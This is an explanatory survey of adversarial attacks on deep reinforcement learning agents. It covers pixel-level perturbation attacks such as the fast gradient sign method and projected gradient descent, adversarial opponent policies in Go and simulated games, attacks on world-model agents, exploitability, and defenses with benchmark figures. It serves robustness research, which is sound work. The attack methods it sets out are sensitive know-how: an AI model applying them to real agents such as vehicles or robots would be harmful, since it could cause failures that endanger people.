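# What attacks on learned agents show about their reliability

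## What is a learned agent, and what counts as breaking one?

A learned agent is a program trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to control something. The network receives information about its environment and picks an action, the environment returns a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers have used this method to build agents that play video games and Go, control robots and drive vehicles.

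Researchers have also found many ways to make such agents fail. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) lowered the scores of game-playing agents by making changes to the screen image that were too small for a person to see. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that defeat a superhuman Go program even though they lose to human amateurs. Whether such failures are evidence about ordinary use depends on what the attacker could change and on what "reliable" means for such agents.

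### An agent that plays Pong

Pong, the video-game version of table tennis, is a convenient small example. In Farama's *Pong*, a standard research edition, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and a built-in computer player moves the left-hand one. Each side tries to get the ball past the other. The agent gets +1 for each rally it wins and −1 for each it loses, and the game ends when one side has won 21 rallies, so the final result ranges from −21 to +21 (*Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2019).

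In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained one network design to play seven Atari games, including Pong, from the screen image. The network's input at each step is called its *observation*. Their software turns each colour frame grey, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the last four frames together. A single frame of Pong would show where the ball is but not which way it is moving, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Each observation is a block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values.

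The network uses these values to compute one number for each joystick input, which estimates the points to come if the agent makes that move. The agent makes the move with the highest number, and that move is its *action*. Pong accepts six inputs, but three duplicate the other three, according to *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019). The agent can therefore only move one way, move the other way or stay put.

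The *policy*, usually written $\pi$, is the whole function from observation to action. Some policies always give the same action for the same observation, while others give a probability for each action and the agent draws one at random. The *reward* is the number that the environment returns after each step: in Pong, +1 or −1 at the end of a rally and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, here one game. During training Mnih and colleagues used a discounted version,

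$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'},$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later points count for less. To measure finished agents, Huang and colleagues dropped the discount and averaged the plain total over ten games.

The network learns from pixels, points and a list of legal moves, without being told what a ball or a paddle is. Its training examples come from its own play. Huang and colleagues note that the training algorithm, and even the network's random starting values, affect which situations turn up in training. Two agents with the same score may therefore have trained on rather different situations.

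After training, developers often freeze the network. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes this as standard practice for safety-critical systems, because further training could introduce new faults after the system has passed its checks. But a frozen policy does not adapt, so an attacker with access to a copy can practise against it for as long as the attack requires.

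### Three ways to make it fail

An *observation attack* changes what the agent observes but not the game itself. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) write the true state as $s$ and the altered version as $\nu(s)$. The agent chooses its action from $\nu(s)$, but the action takes effect in $s$. In Pong, the ball follows its real path while the network receives frames with some pixels changed. The attacker may not alter the ball, the paddles, the score or the network. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. The same mathematics covers sensor error if we assume the most harmful error within the allowed range.

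That range needs a limit, because an attacker who could replace the whole picture would always succeed. The limit is the *perturbation budget*, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon). Researchers most often state it in the max-norm, under which no single value in the observation may change by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is the list of changes, one for each of the 28,224 values. With brightness running from 0 to 1, an ordinary 8-bit image has 256 levels of grey, about 0.004 apart. A budget of 0.001, one of those that Huang and colleagues tried, is smaller than the image format can record.

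The choice of norm matters as much as the size of $\epsilon$. Huang and colleagues also tested a limit on the sum of all the changes, which lets the attacker concentrate them on a few pixels. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, their rule allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 input values from black to white. One attack under this kind of limit drew a false ball below the real one, and a person could easily see the false ball.

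Many attackers cannot edit an agent's input. A trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot change what a rival program reads about other people's orders. Gleave and colleagues point out that a pedestrian can walk in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to its camera image or make a building disappear. They therefore studied *adversarial policies*, which are opponents trained to make one particular agent, the *victim*, fail through legal actions in a shared environment. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and train the opponent by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning. In Pong, such an opponent would control the left-hand paddle, and every frame the victim received would accurately show a legal game.

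An agent can also fail without an attacker when it meets an *off-distribution* situation, one that was absent or very rare in its training. The cause may be an *ordinary change* to the input, such as blur or a shifted camera, which nobody computed from the policy to harm it. It may also be a change in how the world responds. In some versions of Farama's Pong, the emulator carries out every move the agent chooses, while in others it repeats the previous move a quarter of the time. An agent trained in one kind of version and used in the other is playing a game that responds slightly differently to its moves.

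An experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows the difference between a strange situation and a hostile one. In one of their simulated games, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker, which never stood up and lay on the ground in contorted positions, won 86%. The runner had presumably met nothing like that in training, but unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the result, because a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games. In a simulated penalty shoot-out, however, passive or random opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time. Gleave and colleagues conclude that most of the agents they attacked coped with unfamiliar observations that nobody had optimised against them. Two kinds of odd opponent are a small sample, but they show that an agent that fails against an adversary does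 not necessarily fail against other unfamiliar opponents.

Surveys often use a coarser division. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) sorts attacks by whether they alter the observations or the dynamics, which are the rules for how the world moves from one state to the next. Dynamics attacks include pushing a robot or changing a physical parameter, and wear or bad weather can have similar effects without an attacker. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps this division but uses the term "adversarial policy" much more broadly than Gleave and colleagues do, applying it even to a network that adds noise to observations.

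### What the attacker knows

Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they can manipulate. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the design of the model. This is a strong assumption, which NIST justifies as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. A *black-box* attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and at most can submit inputs and read the outputs. *Grey-box* covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the design of the network but not its weights, the numbers set during training.

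Research on agents uses these labels loosely. Huang and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has access to the victim's training environment and, in one variant, also knows its training algorithm and network design. This attacker trains a separate agent on the same game, computes the harmful changes for that agent and applies them to the victim. Under NIST's definitions, this is grey-box. Wang and colleagues call their own attack grey-box because they could run the victim's network on any board position but could not read its weights. This is close to the query access that NIST lists under black-box. It is therefore safer to judge an attack by what the attacker had access to than by its label. A white-box attack shows that a failure exists, but it is weak evidence that an outsider would find it.

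### Average case, worst case and exploitability

*Average-case performance* is the return an agent can expect when situations arise with their normal frequencies. *Worst-case performance* is its return when an adversary picks the most harmful option from a stated set, such as all image changes within a size limit. These two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues construct a toy world with three states in which the best policy under normal conditions gets zero return once an adversary can make one state look like another. A policy that acts at random still gets a positive return, because it ignores the observations that the adversary changes.

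For games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, the standard worst-case measure is *exploitability*. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for a player $i$ with policy $\pi_i$ as

$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)).$$

Here $v_i^*$ is the value of the game, the result player $i$ gets when both sides play perfectly. The *best response* $b(\pi_i)$ is the opposing policy against which $\pi_i$ does worst, and the last term is player $i$'s result against it. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) writes the same quantity from the opponent's side, as how much more a best-responding opponent gets than it would under perfect play.

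Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the formula, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Perfect play chooses each move equally often and has value 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, also does worst against paper. They lose half the rounds, win a quarter and draw a quarter, so their exploitability is 0.25.

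An agent can be highly exploitable even when its results against ordinary opponents don't show it. Timbers and colleagues used a standard algorithm to train an agent on Leduc poker, a small card game used in research. The agent lost about 0.72 per game to a program that approximates perfect play. Its exploitability, summed over both seats, was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who acts at random.

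Exploitability has limits as a measure. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with a single losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness. In Go, nobody can compute a best response, because the game has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points, so a trained adversary's result gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The measure also works less well in cooperative settings. Gleave and colleagues note that even the best possible driver may be exploitable, because driving depends on the cooperation of others.

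### Reliability is a probability

Engineers use "reliability" in a narrower sense than everyday speech does. In *Chapter 1* of a handbook on software reliability, Lyu defines it as the probability of operation without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Lyu also distinguishes a *failure*, in which the user no longer gets the expected service, from a *fault*, the defect that causes it. Software does not wear out, and according to IEEE's *Software Reliability*, a failure occurs when some input or condition triggers a fault that was in the code from the beginning. A successful attack on an agent finds something like a fault, and the number of failures that fault will cause depends on which inputs the agent receives.

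The *operational distribution* (engineers also say operational profile) describes those inputs: the situations that a system will meet in use, with their frequencies. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use it to define the probability of failure per input for image classifiers:

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx.$$

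$I(x)$ equals 1 if the system fails on input $x$ and 0 if it does not, and $Op(x)$ is the probability density of encountering $x$ in use. The training data may not accurately reflect $Op$. Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally balance the data across categories, regardless of how common each category is in real use.

Each of an agent's actions affects what it observes next, so it is more natural to count whole episodes than single frames. If episodes are independent and each fails with probability $\lambda$, the chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-\lambda)^n$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the chance of getting through 1,000 episodes is about 37%. We also have to define failure. For example, a Pong agent whose return drops from 21 to 5 under attack plays worse but still wins the game.

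"An input exists on which the agent fails" is a different kind of statement. It means that $I(x) = 1$ for at least one $x$, but it gives no information about $Op(x)$. The failing inputs may make up a large part of normal use, or a region so small that the agent would almost never enter it by chance. If somebody is trying to steer the agent there, the stated environment has to include that person, and $\lambda$ may be much higher than it would be without an attacker.

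An agent can resist attack and still be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues mention a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture. No perturbation can change its output, but it is useless. A Pong policy that never moves its paddle would likewise be immune to every observation attack.

### What people infer from attacks

People who cite attack results usually want to conclude more than that a bad input exists. They may infer that a policy defeated by a tiny computed change will probably also fail outside its training conditions, such as in new weather, with a new camera or against a new opponent. The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* relies on an optimistic version of this inference when it proposes that preparing agents for the worst case also prepares them for unexpected variation in the real world.

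A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Zhao and colleagues argue that a reliability estimate for a deep-learning classifier is unconvincing if it leaves out evidence about robustness. If the same is true of agents, their safety cases should include attack results, though it is hard to say which claims those results can support.

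The remaining inference is about progress in AI generally. Wang and colleagues asked whether gains in average-case performance also produce worst-case robustness, which would let developers expect more capable systems to become robust without special effort. They concluded from their Go experiments that capability alone is not enough to make a system robust.

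## How small a change to its observations makes a policy fail?

An attack that changes each pixel by one thousandth of the range from black to white is often enough to halve the score of an undefended game-playing agent. Random noise of the same size usually does little harm. A policy much simpler than a neural network shows how both can be true.

### The most harmful small change

Suppose an agent rates a move by a weighted sum of its inputs, $g(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. An attacker who adds a change $\eta_i$ to each input shifts the rating by $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$. Under a max-norm budget of $\epsilon$, each $\eta_i$ can lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ regardless of the others, so the attacker can deal with one input at a time. If the weight is positive, raising the input by the full $\epsilon$ adds the most. If the weight is negative, lowering it by $\epsilon$ does. Either way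 the input contributes $\epsilon |w_i|$, which gives

$$\eta_i = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(w_i), \qquad g(x+\eta) - g(x) = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Reversing every sign lowers the rating by the same amount.

The Pong agent has 28,224 inputs. If all the weights have the same size $w$, some positive and some negative, the chosen change shifts the rating by $28{,}224\,\epsilon w$, because all the contributions have the same sign. If a coin toss instead decides whether each input goes up or down by $\epsilon$, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is $\sqrt{28{,}224}\,\epsilon w = 168\,\epsilon w$. The chosen change moves the rating 168 times as far, although both changes alter every input by the same amount. To match a chosen change of 0.001 per pixel, random noise would have to alter each pixel by 0.168, about a sixth of the full range. A random pattern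 has less than one chance in $10^{61}$ of producing even a tenth of the maximum shift.

An agent can therefore play through millions of noisy frames without meeting a harmful pattern, so its success on them is very weak evidence about how it handles deliberately chosen changes. The factor of 168 is the extreme case. In general the factor is $\sum_i |w_i| / \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which would be only 10 if just 100 inputs had nonzero weights, all of equal size.

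A neural network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given input it behaves roughly like one, with its gradient supplying the weights. The *fast gradient sign method*, which Huang and colleagues took over from research on image classifiers, applies the formula above to that gradient:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for its output and $J$ for a loss that grows as the output moves away from the action the agent currently ranks highest. Huang and colleagues assume that a well-trained agent ranks the right action highest, so the attacker needs no separate source of correct answers. Some agents take the highest-valued move, and that choice has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so Huang and colleagues first convert these agents' values into probabilities. The whole attack takes one forward and one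 backward pass through the network.

The linear picture is only approximate, because the gradient changes as the attacker moves away from the original input. *Projected gradient descent* therefore takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and cutting the total change back to the budget. It is usually stronger than a one-step attack, but not always. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, attacked an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Averaged over budgets up to 0.05, the agent kept 85% of its normal score under a ten-step attack and 79% under the one-step attack. Shifting a rating also changes the agent's choice only if another move overtakes the preferred one, so an agent with a wide margin between its first and second choices may not react. And a wrong move does little harm if the agent can correct it on the next frame.

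### The first attacks on game-playing agents

Huang and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies with DQN, the method of Mnih and colleagues, which learns a value for each move, and with TRPO and A3C, which learn a probability for each move. They trained five policies for each combination of game and algorithm, from different random starting weights, and kept up to three of the best.

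All the combinations were vulnerable, and in many of them an attack budget of 0.001 cut the average return by half or more. DQN policies were the most fragile, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Attacks that concentrated their changes on a few pixels did the most damage at equal budgets.

An 8-bit image cannot record a change of 0.001, so an attacker could not make one through a camera or a video file and would need to change the network's input values directly.

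Huang and colleagues found that changes computed on a separately trained policy did less damage than changes computed on the victim itself, even when the two policies were trained with the same algorithm and differed only in their starting weights. The damage was even smaller when the algorithms also differed. But in most games the changes still lowered returns significantly, especially when larger changes were allowed. Separately trained policies therefore seem to share some weaknesses, which an attacker could exploit without a copy of the victim.

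### What time adds

Unlike an image classifier's mistake, an agent's mistake changes what happens next, and the attacker can disturb the following observation as well. The harm a disturbance does also depends on the agent's situation, a difference hidden by using a single attack budget for all situations. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent in open ground can lose nearly all its information for a while and still recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, which are more sensitive to a given sensor error when they are about to fall than when they are stable.

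Attacks can do much more damage when they account for the later effects of each action, as Zhang and colleagues found with Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 inputs. Their attacks could change each normalised sensor reading by up to 0.05. The robot's controller, trained with PPO, a standard algorithm for continuous control, earned a total reward of about 4,620 without interference. Random noise reduced this to 4,480, and an attack that changed the action as much as possible at every step reduced it to 4,469. A third attack first learned how much each action would reduce the robot's reward over the rest of the episode, then steered it towards the more harmful actions. The total reward fell to 914. With 17 inputs, the linear argument gives a chosen change at most about four times the effect of a random one, which seems too small to explain this drop. Much of the damage appears to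 come from pushing the robot towards states from which it cannot recover.

Attackers can also choose when to attack. Zhang and colleagues cite early work by Lin and colleagues, who attacked only some time steps and tried to lure the agent into a state the attacker chose. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of timing on *world-model agents*, which learn an internal model of their environment and carry an internal state from one frame to the next. The following scores are for one such agent, Dreamer, on four simulated control tasks, under an attack designed to make the agent's predictions disagree with what it observed. Each score is a share of the maximum, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.12.

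| Frames attacked | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.585 |
| First half of the episode | 0.748 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.802 |
| Every second frame | 0.803 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.950 |
| All, with random noise | 0.911 |

Three of these attacks change half the frames, and the early one does the most harm, partly because early damage has longer to reduce the score. Zhang, Tan and colleagues also attribute the greater harm to the agent's internal state, which stays corrupted after the attack stops. An attack on every fourth frame did less harm than random noise on every frame, so clean frames repair that state if they come often enough.

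### Finding the strongest attacker

To study the worst case, Zhang and colleagues defined the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent's task: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for how each action changes the state. Zhang and colleagues add a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing the observations that an attacker may show the agent in place of $s$. If the policy $\pi$ stays fixed, its value under the strongest attacker satisfies

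$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

Only the choice of action $a$ depends on the false observation $\hat s$. The attacker picks the $\hat s$ with the worst consequences, including the later ones counted in $\tilde V(s')$. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the right values.

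The attacker's task is thus itself a decision process. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes its state as the true state, its action as the false observation, and its reward as the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore train the attacker. In one common version, SA-RL, the attacker outputs the false observation directly. In another, PA-AD, it outputs a target action for the victim, and a gradient method then searches for a change to the observation, within the budget, that produces that action. The PA-AD attacker has less to learn when the victim has many sensors and few joints. On large problems, neither method is guaranteed to find the worst case, so the damage they do is a lower bound on what is possible.

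Choosing the best policy is harder than finding the best attacker. Zhang and colleagues proved that the best defence may have to act at random, and that sometimes no policy is best in every state, because protecting one state means giving up value in another. They also proved an upper limit on what an attacker can take:

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

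$V_\pi$ is the policy's normal value, and $D_{TV}$ measures how far the false observation shifts the action probabilities, from 0 for no shift to 1 for a complete one. The constant is $\alpha = 2\,[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\max|R|$, which is about 19,800 times the largest reward when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Since the values of two policies can't differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, the limit is informative only when the probabilities shift by less than about 1%. It is more useful as a guide to training, because developers can train a policy to reduce $D_{TV}$.

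Zhang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the normal training objective. For DQN the penalty is

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*),\; -c\Big\},$$

where $Q$ is the learned value of a move, $a^*$ is the move the agent prefers on the clean frame and $c$ is a small constant. Training reduces the penalty until $a^*$ leads every other move by at least $c$ on all the frames the attacker could show. The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly. One solution is to approximate it with a multi-step attack. Another is to calculate an upper bound for the whole set, which can also prove for some frames that no change within the budget alters the action.

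A ten-step attack that could change each pixel by at most 1/255, or one grey level, cut an ordinary DQN agent's score in Pong from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. The agent with the penalty still scored 21. Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack for 50 steps against their most robust agents, and it did no further damage. In other games, the protection was partial. In Bank Heist, the ordinary agent's score fell from 1,308 to 56, while a defended agent's fell from 1,245 to 1,006. In Road Runner, a defended agent's score fell from about 34,000 to 20,400.

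The more obvious defence is *adversarial training*, in which the agent trains under attack to learn to withstand it. In its simple form, this worked badly. A Pong agent trained with half its frames under attack scored 10 in normal play and still lost every rally under attack. After such training, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, scored 174 without any attack, compared with 3,168 after normal training. An agent that fails constantly during training has few successes to learn from.

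### How far defended policies hold

Newer methods do better, mostly by controlling how attacks are used in training. Li, Lv and colleagues (*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, 2025) trained agents with BAR-PPO against an attacker that tries to change the agent's action probabilities rather than minimise its return. They tested the method with six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD, and reported the median of 17 training runs. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, 2026) introduced Advis, which estimates worst-case returns by reweighting episodes the agent has already played. They tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. The table gives the return without an attack, then the return under the most damaging attack. Budgets are in normalised sensor units.

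| Simulated robot | Budget | Ordinary PPO (Li and colleagues) | BAR-PPO (Li and colleagues) | Advis (Andam and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3,081 → 79 | 3,684 → 1,340 | 2,600 → 1,569 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 4,662 → 336 | 4,732 → 2,699 | 4,627 → 2,155 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 0.15 | 5,048 → −213 | 4,837 → 3,181 | 4,781 → 4,111 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.15 | 5,381 → −3,107 | 5,024 → 2,825 | – |

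The defended robots lose between 14% and 64% of their return, while the ordinary ones lose nearly all of it or more. Results vary a lot between runs. For example, the worst-case figure for Advis on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 1,463. The two studies used different agents and attackers, so the last two columns can't be used to judge which method is better.

All such figures depend on how hard the testers tried. Andam and colleagues ran 432 versions of PA-AD, differing only in their training settings, against six defences. The settings that worked best against one defence were mostly not the best against another. A tester who reuses a few attackers from an earlier paper may therefore mistake a weak defence for a robust one. Under attack on HalfCheetah, WocaR, a defence from 2022, fell from 4,723 points to 2,270 in the tests by Li and colleagues, and from 5,666 to −89 in those by Andam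 and colleagues. More thorough attacks probably explain part of the difference, but Andam and colleagues had also retrained the agents and left out a smoothing term that earlier work had added to several methods. They chose each method's final training settings partly by results against the same attackers, which tends to inflate the reported scores, including those of Advis.

An agent protected at one attack budget may not be protected at another. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, HalfCheetah agents trained against attacks of one fixed size withstood attacks of that size but did much worse against clearly smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes widened the range. Adjusting the size to how much loss the agent could tolerate in each situation worked even better, although the experiments cover only this robot. None of these budgets covers blur or rotation,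 which can change many pixels by far more than one grey level.

Vulnerability also differs between tasks. Mohan and colleagues tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence in the spacecraft task and a simplified motorway simulation. Without any defence, one spacecraft agent kept only 59% of its normal score under the ten-step attack, while the motorway agents kept at least 97% under every attack. The motorway scores are not all evidence of robustness. One motorway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including defences that badly distorted another motorway agent's input. A policy that largely ignores its observations would produce the same result. The attacks on another motorway agent limited the combined size of all changes. With 25 inputs, a limit of 0.05 allows a change of only 0.01 to each input if the attacker spreads the change evenly.

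Some of the defences in that study did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones drove one spacecraft agent's score far below zero. Averaging the last three observations was the most reliable defence, raising the 59% to 75%.

### Agents that predict their surroundings

World-model agents have also proved vulnerable so far, even though they can compare each frame with the one they predicted. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested four agents of the Dreamer family on 20 tasks. On the ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots, Dreamer averaged 0.804 of the maximum score under random noise and 0.402 under an attack on its predictions. Other attacks were usually stronger. In 32 of the 80 pairings of agent and task, the most damaging attack was one that lowered the agent's estimate of how well it would do. In another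 28, it was one that made the agent's actions more random.

The agent's internal state gives the attacker an extra target. *CIVA* (2026) reports that steering this state over many frames worked better than optimising the change to each frame separately, even when the attacker had to finish each change before the agent's next step. The agent's design also matters. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) could corrupt the internal state of all four models it tested, but could distort the predicted dynamics of only three. The exception was r2Dreamer, whose prediction module receives no direct input from the observation. Another model, Cosmos 3, was easy to push into wrong predictions but harder to push into a particular wrong prediction.

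Zhang, Tan and colleagues found that simple filters, which compress or smooth the image, recovered part of the lost score. Much of that benefit vanished under an *adaptive attack*, one that the attacker develops against the system with the filter in place.

Here too, weak tests make agents look safer than they are. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) automated the search for effective attack settings and tested it on the agent DreamerV3 across 46 tasks. Their normalised measure of lost reward rose from 0.497 to 1.034 on Atari games and from 0.319 to 0.682 on control tasks. The search also varied the budget, so these figures do not measure the damage at any single budget.

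### Must robustness cost return?

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to give up some normal performance to be safe under attack. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) argues that the states responsible for this conflict are extremely rare in complex tasks. If those states are set aside, the altered frame always has the same best action as the real one, so a policy that always takes the best action for the frame it sees loses nothing. On this view, the policy that performs best without an attack also performs best under one, and trained networks are fragile because they only approximate that policy.

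Results in practice do not yet match this argument. Li and colleagues, who accept it, compared normal training with training against the strongest attacker they could build. Training against the attacker gave much better worst-case returns but lowered normal returns by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah. They attribute the loss to the way training searches for a policy, rather than to the goal it is given. Good but fragile policies score terribly against the strongest attacker, so training cannot pass through them to reach better ones and often settles for a safe, mediocre policy. In a toy problem with two states, this happened from about a third of the starting points. Training against their weaker attacker leaves more routes open. In normal conditions, BAR-PPO earned more than ordinary PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, and 4% to 7% less on Ant and HalfCheetah. Zhang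 and colleagues had earlier found that their penalty raised a simulated humanoid's normal return from 5,271 to 6,624.

These results are good evidence that much of the return robust agents lose in normal conditions is due to how developers train them, but they do not show that this loss can always be eliminated. In the tests by Andam and colleagues, Advis had the best worst-case return on Hopper and Walker2d, but other methods had returns more than a third higher on both in normal conditions. The theoretical argument also depends on the assumption that an allowed change never alters the right action, which is probably true for a change of one grey level in Pong but may not be for a sensor error of 0.15 in a robot that is about to fall.

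The defense tested by Venkatesh and colleagues can still make an agent too cautious when nobody is attacking it. Their agent keeps a list of all the true states that fit its observations so far, and takes the action with the best worst-case value over that list. In two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from this rule for choosing actions. Training on attacked observations with an ordinary learning target and an ordinary choice of action gave about the same results as standard training. But in the simpler grid world, the list rarely shrank to a single state, so the agent kept guarding against states it was not in.

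## Do policies that break under attack also fail under ordinary changes?

Game-playing policies that fail under computed attacks often fail badly under ordinary changes too, such as shifting the picture by one or two pixels. But training that protects a policy from the attacks usually doesn't protect it from these shifts, and it can make the policy more sensitive to changes in brightness. A policy's performance under attack is therefore a poor guide to its performance with a new camera or a new level.

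### Small changes that nobody computed

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, trained agents on five Atari games with double DQN, a refinement of DQN. Korkmaz then altered every frame they received in one of six ways: shifting, rotating or blurring the image, tilting its perspective, adding compression artifacts, or changing its brightness and contrast. These changes require no knowledge of the policy. Korkmaz compared them with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the agent choose a different action.

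Each game has its own scoring scale, so Korkmaz reports a normalised *impact*:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{min}}}.$$

An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the agent got the lowest score the game allows. A Pong agent that falls from 21 to −20.6 loses 41.6 of a possible 42 points, which is an impact of 0.99. The table gives averages over ten runs. The shifts were at most two pixels in either direction, and the rotations were between 1.4 and 5 degrees.

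| Game | Computed attack | Shift | Rotation | Blur | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.979 | 0.966 |
| James Bond | 0.451 | 0.865 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.913 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| River Raid | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.951 |
| Time Pilot | 0.567 | 0.623 | 0.581 | 0.589 | 0.663 |

In Pong, the shift, the blur and the brightness change each reduced the agent's score to the minimum of −21. If we also count perspective and compression, the ordinary change had a greater impact than the attack in 24 of 30 comparisons. Many of the gaps are smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The attack also minimises the size of the change rather than the agent's score, so a stronger attack would probably have done more damage.

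Ordinary changes to the image can do as much harm as an optimised attack, even though random noise does little, because they far exceed the usual attack budgets. When a bright ball on a dark background moves by one pixel, the pixel values at its edges change by most of the range from black to white, yet a person hardly notices the shift.

Korkmaz therefore compared the images with LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. By this measure, the tilted image was closer to the original than the attacked one in all five games. But LPIPS was designed for photographs, and it is only a rough guide for Atari screens. Some of the changes were also easy to see. The River Raid setting multiplies each pixel's brightness by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which turns everything darker than about 115 black on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The settings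 also differ from game to game, so if Korkmaz chose them for the damage they did, they are partly fitted to the agents.

### Agents trained on one fixed picture

An Atari emulator draws the same wall in the same place, with the same brightness, in every game. The preprocessing is fixed too, and Korkmaz's agents never trained on varied images. A one-pixel shift of the whole screen is therefore entirely outside their training distribution, and nothing in training penalised a policy for relying on exact pixel positions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the simplest explanation for fragile image classifiers may also be that nothing in their training requires them to be robust.

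An earlier experiment supports this view. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, blackened one pixel at a time and measured how much worse the agent's choice of move became. In Road Runner, an ordinary agent was most sensitive to pixels in a part of the screen that its character cannot enter.

The ordinary changes also last for the whole episode, so the agent never gets the clean frames that helped world-model agents recover from attacks.

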